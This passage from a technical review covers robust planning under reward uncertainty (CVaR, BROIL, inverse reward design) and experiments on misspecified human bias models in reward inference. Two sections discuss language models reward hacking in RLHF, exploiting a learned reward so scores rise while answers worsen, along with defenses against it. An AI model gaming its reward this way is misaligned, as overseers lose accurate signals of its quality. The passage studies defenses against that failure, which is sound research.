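
CVaR can also be written as the result of a game against an adversary who changes the posterior:

CVaR = min over q of Σ qᵢ (Rᵢ·u), where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / (1 − α) and Σ qᵢ = 1

The adversary chooses new probabilities q for the reward functions, but can't multiply any of the old ones by more than 1/(1 − α). It does the most damage by raising the probability of the reward function under which the policy does worst to its limit, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This puts all the probability on the worst fraction 1 − α of the posterior.

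The limits on q in this dual form define an ambiguity set around the posterior. At α = 0, the set contains only the posterior, and CVaR is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, the set grows to include every distribution over the reward functions with nonzero posterior probability, and CVaR becomes the worst case among those functions.

The kitchen decision depends only on how likely the adversary can make d = −1. Stocking only snacks is worth less than 0.3 once that probability exceeds 35%. The posterior probability is 21%, so the adversary can raise it to 35% when α is 0.4 and to 100% at any α above 0.79.

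A softer version lets the adversary choose any q but charges for moving away from the posterior. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the charge, multiplied by a price κ. A choice with an uncertain reward r is then worth

−κ log E[exp(−r/κ)]

where the expectation is over the posterior. A very high price gives the average reward and a very low one gives the worst case. In the snack example, stocking only snacks is worth 0.38 at κ = 2 and 0.15 at κ = 1, and the buyer switches to both foods when κ falls below about 1.5.

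If the posterior is a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², the formula reduces to μ − s²/(2κ). Developers of language models already use penalties of this form when several reward models score an answer differently. For posteriors of other shapes, the penalty can be too large. At κ = 0.1, the reduced formula gives the snacks a value of −2.7, although they are worth at least −1 under every reward function in the example. For posteriors with heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest measures like CVaR.

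### BROIL's linear program

BROIL, the method that Brown and colleagues introduced, maximizes a mixture of the average and the CVaR:

λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR

BROIL plans for the average reward at λ = 1 and considers only the tail at λ = 0. In the snack example at α = 0.9, a kitchen with only snacks scores 0.58λ − (1 − λ) = 1.58λ − 1, and one with both foods scores 0.3. BROIL therefore returns to the snacks-only kitchen once λ exceeds 0.82.

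To turn this into a problem that a computer can solve efficiently, the method starts from N reward functions drawn from the posterior. Each policy's return Rᵢ·u is linear in u, and so is the average return. The CVaR is not linear, but it equals

max over c of [c − Σ pᵢ max(0, c − Rᵢ·u) / (1 − α)]

The variable c is a cutoff between ordinary and bad outcomes. Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the objective, but subtracts 1/(1 − α) times as much under every reward function whose return is below c. The two effects balance when those reward functions have a total probability of 1 − α, which puts c at the upper end of the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes.

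The last obstacle is the max inside the sum. BROIL replaces each of these terms with a new unknown zᵢ, which has to be at least 0 and at least c − Rᵢ·u. Because the objective penalizes zᵢ, the solver makes it as small as those two conditions allow, and the smallest allowed value is the original term. The result is a linear program:

maximize λ Σ pᵢ Rᵢ·u + (1 − λ) [c − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to zᵢ ≥ c − Rᵢ·u and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

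together with the usual conditions that make u a valid occupancy measure. For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions and 2,000 sampled reward functions, the program has 400 unknowns for u, 2,000 for the zᵢ and one for c.

BROIL can also compare each policy with the demonstrator by replacing Rᵢ·u with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues call this version baseline regret. It differs from the regret defined above, which compares each policy with the best policy.

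### Aging machines and red squares

One experiment with BROIL concerns a factory with aging machines. At each of four stages of a machine's age, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a small chance of being very high, especially for old machines. There were no demonstrations, so the 2,000 reward functions were drawn from a prior. The value of α was 0.99.

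The policy that minimizes the average cost never replaces parts. With λ = 0, the factory sometimes replaces parts at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improve the CVaR for a small loss in the average. Choosing at random can be a sensible hedge, because a machine that gets new parts half the time is only half exposed to each of the two uncertain costs.

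The other experiment used a single ambiguous demonstration on a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs. The demonstrator reached the exit without entering a red square, but never visited the top right of the grid, where a shortcut to the exit crosses red. The policy that maximizes average reward takes the shortcut. The pure CVaR policy does too, because some of the sampled reward functions make white squares costly and red ones only slightly worse. Under those functions, a long detour over white is riskier than the shortcut. The baseline-regret version avoids red at λ = 0, because the demonstrator did, and begins to take the shortcut as λ increases.

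Both versions of BROIL did better across the posterior than maximum entropy IRL and LPAL, a method that matches feature totals. But Brown and colleagues scored every policy on reward functions from the same posterior BROIL used for planning. The comparison therefore shows that the linear program works, but it can't show whether the posterior was good.

The program is fast. It took 119 seconds on a laptop for a grid of 60 by 60 squares, not counting the time needed to sample the posterior.

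### Problems too large for a linear program

A linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, so BROIL can't control a robot arm. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapt it to such tasks. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a neural network policy in small steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
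2. Add up the reward of these runs under every sampled reward function.
3. Use the totals to find the cutoff c.
4. Adjust the policy to do better under a weighted sum of the reward functions. Each has weight λpᵢ, plus (1 − λ)pᵢ/(1 − α) if the policy's total under it is at or below the cutoff.

The extra weight in the last step is the adversary's reweighting from the dual form of CVaR. Applying it takes more computation than ordinary training but no additional runs, because the same runs can be scored under every reward function.

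In one test, a simulated robot could cross a gray area on the way to its goal. Crossing had a 70% chance of a bonus of 40 or 50, a 20% chance of no effect, a 5% chance of a penalty of 40, and a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The average was a gain of 5, but the worst 10% of cases averaged a loss of 270. The robot drove straight across when λ was high and took the long way around when it was low.

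A second test is more informative about inference. A robot had to learn to pick up trash and avoid a gray border from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. In the preferred demonstrations, the robot also spent more time in the white area, so the comparisons were also consistent with a reward for simply being there. The average reward function gave being in the white area about as much weight as picking up trash. A robot that planned for this average picked up 1.6 pieces of trash per episode, while one using PG-BROIL with the same kind of posterior picked up 8.4. Some of the sampled reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, so a cautious robot couldn't rely on staying there for reward. On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

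These scores are for the best value of λ that Javed and colleagues tried, which was 0.8 for the trash robot and 0.3 for Boxing. Someone who didn't know the true reward couldn't have picked λ this way. Training also became unstable near λ = 0. In the gray-area test, the policy for λ = 0 had a lower average and a lower CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2.

### Bounds on the loss of a given policy

To judge whether an existing policy is safe to use, Brown and Niekum estimate how much worse it might be than the best policy. They draw N reward functions from the posterior, find the best policy for each, and calculate how much the existing policy loses relative to it. They then sort the losses from smallest to largest and take a high percentile. Because a sample might understate the percentile, they move a little further up the list. With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile is around the 950th loss, and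 for 95% confidence they use the 961st.

On random 9 by 9 grids, this method gave an average bound of 0.94 from one demonstration, and the bound held in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, which holds for every reward function, would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same figure.

Ignoring the posterior can also produce the wrong ranking. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum compared a careful driver who preferred the right lane with one who deliberately hit other cars. The single demonstration showed someone changing lanes at random without collisions. A worst-case bound based on feature totals rated the aggressive driver safer because that driver's lane use was closer to the demonstration, while the percentile bound correctly rated the careful driver safer.

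But the confidence level covers only sampling error within the posterior, so a 95% bound can be invalid if the behavior model is wrong. When the simulated demonstrators chose a random action 20% of the time and the observer set β to 50, which assumes near-perfect choices, the bounds were often below the true loss. They were accurate with β above 1 and up to 10.

### Planning around a designer's oversights

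Written reward functions cause problems similar to those with demonstrations, because designers tend to think only of the situations they are designing for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. They model the designer as noisily rational, and so more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behavior in the training environment.

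In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward function for crossing a map of dirt and grass, and the robot then meets lava. The training map had no lava, so any reward for lava would have led to the same behavior there. The posterior therefore contains some reward functions that make lava terrible and others that make it harmless. The robot's planner scores each step by the lowest reward among the sampled reward functions, so it avoids lava. In the experiments, robots using this method entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw terrain measurements. The method did worse when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a familiar terrain.

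Taking the minimum separately at each step is more pessimistic than taking it over a whole route, since the adversary can change reward functions along the way, but it worked better. Over a whole route, a single sampled reward function has to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain, and a modest sample may not include one. The choice of reference point also mattered. The best of the three they tried was the average features of the behavior that the written reward produced in training. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

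### Robust regret for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model can learn to exploit errors in a learned reward function, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. One defense is to plan for the worst case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this planning should target regret rather than value.

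For a single prompt, let r̂ᵢ be the learned reward of answer i and πᵢ the probability of giving it. An adversary may change the rewards by a total of ε. If the adversary wants to lower the policy's value, the best move is to subtract ε from the answer it gives most often, and the policy is then worth

Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ − ε maxᵢ πᵢ

If the adversary wants to increase the policy's regret, the best move is to add ε to a good answer that the policy seldom gives. The regret becomes

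ε + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − ε πᵢ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ

Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and ε = 1. Maximizing the worst-case value splits the probability equally between the first two answers. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives 60% to the first and 40% to the second, so it still hedges but favors the answer with the higher learned reward. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the answers correctly and is wrong only about the gaps between them, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the value policy's.

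Minimax regret is NP-hard in general, but here a simple rule solves each prompt separately. For training, the method adds a small bonus to the learned reward. The experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters, and a reward model that played no part in training judged the answers.

| Method | Highest score from the separate reward model |
| --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
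| GRPO, a standard method with no protection | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method with no protection | 1.20 |
| Average of several reward models, minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Worst-case value did worse than no protection, which is a strong argument against using it carelessly. The test is weaker evidence about human biases, though. A bias that most raters share, such as a preference for flattering answers, could change the ranking itself, and then the theorem doesn't apply. If the separate reward model had the same bias, the test wouldn't detect it either.

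Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also maximize worst-case value, but let the adversary choose any true reward that has a given correlation with the learned one in the situations that a reference policy visits. Every candidate also has the same mean and variance under the reference policy, which gives them a common baseline and scale. The resulting planner maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the penalty grows as the assumed correlation falls. In five environments, including one with a language model, it had better worst-case results than an earlier method and similar true rewards. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and the correlation is usually unknown. Liu and colleagues chose it by trying several values, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic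 control to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

### What caution costs and what it misses

If the 79.0% is right, a buyer who stocks both foods gives up 0.28 per meal on average. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what is at stake, which can't be determined from the data. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, while the vacuum can risk being wrong. They also warn that a car designed to consider only the worst outcomes might never merge onto a busy highway.

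Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. The robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this "blindness to success". In Liampas's method, the robot plans cautiously at first but keeps asking a person to compare reward functions in the new environments it meets. As the answers narrow the posterior, the robot has less reason to avoid things just because they are unfamiliar.

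The opposite failure is harder to fix. The adversary behind CVaR can multiply a posterior probability by at most 1/(1 − α), so a reward function with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a very improbable one stays improbable. Suppose the buyer relies on model A alone, but the person prefers salad and is tempted by snacks. After seven snacks in ten meals, the buyer's probability for d = −1 is 1.8%. At α = 0.9 the adversary can raise this to 18%, which is below the 35% needed to change the decision, so the buyer still fills the kitchen with snacks. At α = 0.95 the adversary can raise it to 36%, and the buyer switches to buying both foods. After 70 snacks in 100 meals, the adversary would have to multiply the probability by nearly 10¹⁷, so no ordinary value of α would help.

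Adding more models isn't always enough. For the person who always eats with a health-conscious friend, averaging over A and B left the observer almost certain that the person prefers salad, so CVaR at α = 0.9 favors a kitchen with only salads, which is the worst choice for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same limit for their robot. If the robot represented terrain only by color values, probably none of its candidate reward functions would come close to the true one, and being pessimistic about them wouldn't help.

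A range for the bias can protect the buyer in some of these cases. If the person takes the snack at 70% of meals, a buyer who allows for a pull of temptation anywhere from 0 to 2 will stock both foods, whether after ten meals or ten thousand. But a buyer whose range stops at 0.5 will stock only snacks, even if the true pull is 2.

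## Testing whether hedging prevents wrong conclusions

To test whether hedging prevents wrong conclusions, experimenters have to know the right ones. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, explains why this rules out most experiments with real people. The experimenters would have to infer what each participant wanted from choices or statements that the participant's biases may have affected. If they misjudged those biases, they would be checking conclusions against wrong answers without noticing. Simulated demonstrators avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses their reward functions and biases.

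A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose a reward function and a bias, and simulate a demonstrator that has both.
2. Infer the reward function with each behavior model alone, and again with the hedge.
3. Repeat the inference with the true model removed from the list.
4. Plan with each result, and score the plan under the true reward function.
5. Check whether the stated probabilities match how often the conclusions are right.

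Step 3 is the most informative. When the true model is on the list and the prior weights are accurate, Bayesian averaging is already known to be calibrated, so a good result only confirms that the code works.

For step 4, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use a convenient scale:

regret = 1 − (reward earned − reward of a random policy) / (best possible reward − reward of a random policy)

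The best plan scores 0, a random one scores 1, and a plan that pursues the opposite of what the person wants can score above 1. The observer should plan for a new environment, since in the original one they could match the demonstrator by copying. The experimenter also has to choose the new environments in advance. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that some environments greatly amplify small errors in a reward function, so an experimenter free to pick any environment could make any method look bad.

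Measuring calibration takes many runs. If an observer makes 100 statements with 95% confidence, chance alone typically moves the share that are correct by about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 statements, the variation falls to about 0.7 points.

### The test applied to the snack example

The snack example is small enough to work out the whole test exactly. Suppose one person chooses as in model A, another chooses as in model B, and a third always eats with the health-conscious friend, who is on neither list. Each person is equally likely to prefer snacks or salads. The observer sees ten of one person's meals and then stocks the kitchen with snacks, salads or both. As before, the regret per meal is 0 for the right food alone, 2 for the wrong food alone and 0.7 for both. The table gives the average regret per meal over all possible records of ten meals.

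| How the person chooses | Model A alone | Model B alone | Average of A and B | Average of A and B, planned with CVaR at α = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in model A | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| As in model B (tempted) | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| With the friend | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

An observer who ignored the meals would always stock both foods, for a regret of 0.70.

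When the true model is on the list, averaging does worse than the right model but much better than the wrong one. If half of all people choose as in A and half as in B, averaging has a mean regret of 0.41, compared with 0.52 for model A alone and 0.54 for model B alone. Cautious planning raises the mean regret to 0.57, but people then end up with only the food they don't want 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for averaging without caution and 24% for model A.

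Averaging also prevents nearly all confident errors about these people. Model A assigns more than 95% probability to the wrong preference for 37% of tempted people, and model B does so for 27% of people who choose as model A describes. The average does so for at most 0.3% of either group.

With the friend, every method does worse than ignoring the meals, and the average is confidently wrong for 37% of people, the same share as for model A alone.

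### Why accurate predictions are the wrong score

Scoring each method by how well it predicts unseen behavior can't distinguish the right answer from its opposite, because "A with d = +1" and "B with d = −1" predict every future meal equally well. Such scoring would otherwise be much easier, since it doesn't require knowing the true rewards.

An experiment by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, shows how misleading the score can be in a larger task. They simulated agents in random 14-by-14 mazes, each with a reward or penalty on seven squares. The agents were optimal, shortsighted, naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six kinds also had a noisy version, making 12 kinds in all.

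The observer had no formula for these biases. Instead, a neural network learned to turn reward functions into behavior the way the agents did. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, whose layers imitate the repeated passes of ordinary planning. To infer a reward function, they adjusted it until the network's output matched the agent's behavior. They then moved the walls and measured how often the result predicted the agent's next action. These are the figures for the optimal agents:

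| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the possible reward earned by planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, starting from a planner trained on optimal agents | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner from agents with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assume near-optimal planning and calculate it exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

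The method that predicted actions best earned almost no reward, while the worst predictor earned nearly all the available reward, even though its predictions were barely better than guessing among the five possible actions. Predicting actions was hard for every method because several actions are often equally good.

The method in the top row only required the planner and the rewards to fit the behavior jointly, which they can do even if the rewards are meaningless to any other planner. It earned the same 2.6% from all 12 kinds of agent, which suggests that this happened.

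### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether learning the planner works better than assuming the wrong one. They used the same kind of network throughout to make the comparison fair. For the assumed planners, they trained the network on simulated optimal or noisily rational agents. For the learned planners, they either trained it on 7,000 agents with known rewards, or first trained it on optimal agents and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

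On average across the 12 kinds of agent, assuming optimality earned 67.0% of the possible reward and assuming noisy rationality earned 79.7%. Learning the planner earned 86.4% without known rewards and 89.5% with them. The gain was largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive ones among them, learning from known rewards earned 98.5%, while assuming noisy rationality earned 77.3%.

Assuming optimality did about as well as learning for biased agents without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that these agents usually still reached the best square, and that an observer who knows that square can plan almost perfectly. These mazes are therefore a weak test of hedging. A better test would include tasks where the bias changes which outcome the agent reaches, as temptation does in the snack example.

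Exact planning is very valuable when the assumed model is nearly right, but it doesn't make up for ignoring noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it beat both learned planners for all six kinds of agent without noise. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning dwarfed the benefit of learning, since exact planning earned 98.1% from optimal agents and the learned planners earned less than 90%. Their full results are less one-sided, because exact planning earned only 8.7% from noisily rational agents and averaged 71.9% over all 12 kinds.

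Later work largely removed the loss from approximate planning. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a planner. They reran the maze benchmark with 5,000 training examples and scored close to the maximum for every kind of agent. Their method matched or beat the older method with known rewards in every case.

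The method also worked on simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrator reached toward the place where an object should go, without picking it up. The robot still learned to move the object, scoring 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods made no progress. In another test, the demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal, and the learner scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.96. That score required 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labeled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states each, the score fell to 0.50.

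Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, their method converges to the posterior mean of the reward function. If the training data contained several kinds of demonstrator, this would amount to Bayesian model averaging without having to write down the models. But they report results for each kind of demonstrator separately, so their experiments don't show how well the method works on a mixture. The method also returns only the mean, so a cautious planner can't tell from it how much the plausible reward functions vary.

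Its guarantee applies only if new demonstrators behave like those in the training data, whose rewards must be known. In the snack example, an observer would need meal records from many people whose food preferences were already certain, including a realistic proportion of people who are tempted. Those records are hard to collect for the same reason that Chan and colleagues used simulations.

### What a wrong single model costs

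In 2021 experiments, Chan and colleagues measured the damage from a wrong model without the complication of approximate planning. They changed the planning formula in eight ways to produce, for example, shortsighted, optimistic and loss-averse agents. Each agent acted in random environments with ten states and two actions. The observer saw up to 30 steps and calculated the exact posterior over 64 possible reward functions.

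The score was the log loss, −log P(true reward function | data). An observer who ignored the data and gave all 64 reward functions equal probability would score log 64, or 4.16. A score above 4.16 means that the inference lowered the probability of the true reward function. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased agent as noisily rational can do worse than ignoring the data, as happens with the tempted person in the snack example.

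Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred rewards much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This was true even when the observer confused two forms of shortsightedness, a low discount factor and a limit on the number of steps planned. These results suggest that a list of candidate models doesn't need the exact strength of every bias. But they tested one model at a time and never averaged over a list.

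A bias can also make behavior more informative. In a driving simulator with four possible reward functions, guessing gives a log loss of 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued, so an observer inferring their reward function did little better than guessing, with a log loss of 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, which reduced the log loss to 0.690. The observer knew the correct planning horizon in both cases. An observer who has to average over several horizons would lose some of this information, and a test of hedging should measure how much.

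Hong and colleagues (2022) studied how the error in the inferred reward grows as the human model gets worse. Their adversarial construction, mentioned earlier, works for any task with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any record of behavior, it gives a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible value.

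The construction changes the demonstrator's behavior only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The only recorded choice is 1, so the observer infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and the person is attracted to numbers extremely close to 1. The interval is so narrow that this attraction hardly changes the person's overall behavior. A real person is unlikely to have a bias that coincides so exactly with the recorded choices.

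Their bound for less contrived cases is

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed policies, under the true reward function. The result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a concave function of the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a small maze where this fails, because going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

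The bound can be correct but too loose to help. In the snack example, suppose d can be any number from −1 to 1 and a tempted person has d = −1. Then D is 0.46 and c is 0.045, so the bound limits the squared error to about 20. But the squared error in this range can't exceed 4, and an observer who uses model A and infers d = +1 reaches that maximum.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring. In each case, a small difference in behavior led to a small error in the inferred reward. In three small mazes, the demonstrators underestimated either the chance of slipping or the value of later rewards. In a moon landing game, they misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning the controls. The result for partly trained demonstrators may not extend to all learners, given the limits proved in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

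Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The observer had to infer the landing pad's position. As they moved the observer's assumed model from near-optimal play toward the players' real behavior, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. A better model therefore helped, but again each observer used only one.

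### Adjusting for how reliably people choose

Ghosal and colleagues tested a modest safeguard. They kept the noisily rational model but estimated β from calibration tasks, in which the demonstrator pursued a reward function the observer already knew. They compared this with the usual default of β = 1 and with an observer who knew the true bias. The tests used a 10 by 10 grid of colored tiles with 1,000 possible reward functions.

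When the demonstrator was both shortsighted and overly focused on the most intense rewards, the default had a regret of 0.37. Fitting β reduced it to 0.11, and knowing the true bias reduced it to 0.05. For optimistic demonstrators, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, fitting β made no difference. With these demonstrators, the best β for one reward function was often wrong for another, and the noisily rational model sometimes fitted the behavior badly under every reward function.

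Even when a model fit the demonstrator's behavior well, the observer sometimes couldn't find the right reward function. Extremely shortsighted demonstrators, with a discount factor of 0.1, behaved almost exactly like noisily rational ones, but many reward functions explained their behavior equally well.

Setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low. If the demonstrator makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. With a low β, the posterior stays closer to the prior. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a lower β when its true value is uncertain.

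In the snack example, lowering β makes the observer less confident but doesn't change which food it thinks the person prefers. Suppose the observer calibrates β on tempted people, half known to prefer the snack and half known to prefer salad. These people choose their preferred food 61% of the time, so the fitted β is 0.45. If a new person then chooses the snack at seven of ten meals, the observer assigns a probability of 86% to "prefers the snack", compared with 98.2% when β = 1. It still favors the snack even if the person is tempted and prefers salad.

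Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, showing them on screen how many points each color was worth. Because the researchers set these values, they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. The participants steered an agent through the grid under time pressure on slippery ground, and also compared pairs of finished routes. Fitting β improved inference from the steering (p = 0.02) but not significantly from the comparisons (p = 0.34), which people found easy. It helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). But people who have been told what to value may not be tempted by anything else, so this design can miss the biases that matter most.

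A 2026 paper by Horter, Markham and colleagues, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, sets β separately for every comparison between two answers. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then uses

β = σ(k(τ − D))

where τ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the inferred reward.

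The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with any of the fixed values of β gave the unbiased answer about 1.7% of the time. Training with the adjusted β raised this to 67.6%, above the model's 42.4% before training. On any one question, three biased votes outweigh one unbiased vote unless the β of the biased votes is less than a third of the unbiased vote's, so the method needs a judge that can clearly distinguish biased votes from unbiased ones.

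Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time. The judge also needed 20 labeled examples of each bias, because its verdicts were systematically reversed for some biases. The method can thus correct a bias that someone has already identified, but the test doesn't show whether it protects against an unknown one. The test also relied on questions with correct answers, and questions about what a person values often don't have them.

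### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the full procedure of averaging over a list of bias models and then planning cautiously. No other published study seems to either, although one might use a different name for the procedure.

Several papers come close to testing whether hedging across behavior models prevents wrong conclusions. Evans and colleagues averaged over types of planner, but they compared the results with human judgments instead of known rewards. Bobu and colleagues tested a robot arm whose model lacked the feature people cared about, but its only behavior model was noisy rationality with an unknown β. BROIL's experiments tested cautious planning without checking whether the posterior was right. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)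 also combine a posterior over rewards with a concern for bad outcomes, but both assume a noisily rational demonstrator. Bajgar and colleagues assume one too, though they note that Bayesian IRL can be extended to a demonstrator model that isn't fully known.

The missing experiment could use mazes like those of Shah and colleagues, with exact planning and with small rewards placed where they would tempt a shortsighted or naive agent. The list of candidate models could contain the five whose computing requirements were compared earlier: a noisily rational agent, one that overlooks some passages, one that looks two steps ahead, and naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The demonstrators should include all five kinds, plus agents with two biases and agents under an outside influence like the health-conscious friend.

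The experiment should vary averaging and caution separately:

| | Plan for the average reward | Plan with CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One behavior model | The usual method | Caution without hedging over models |
| Average over the list | Hedging without caution | The full procedure |

Without testing all four combinations, we can't tell whether a good result for the full procedure comes entirely from caution. In the snack example, averaging lowers the typical regret, while caution makes the worst outcome rare. The comparison should also include an observer who ignores the data, one who copies the demonstrator, and one who knows the true model.

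Testing lists that omit the true model takes little extra computation. Once the observer has a posterior over rewards and a marginal likelihood under each of the five models, they can average over any shorter list by reweighting those results. One set of planning runs therefore covers the five single models, the full list and the five lists with one model missing. The test should also vary the amount of data, for example from 10 to 1,000 observed actions, because more data can strengthen a wrong conclusion.

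The results could count against hedging in two ways. If the full procedure has higher regret than ignoring the data when the true model is missing, the observer needs a way to detect this before acting. If conclusions to which it assigns 95% probability are right much less than 95% of the time, a cautious planner that relies on those probabilities isn't cautious enough. The snack example already fails both checks when the friend is present. The larger experiment would show how often this happens when the missing bias only partly resembles the ones on the list.
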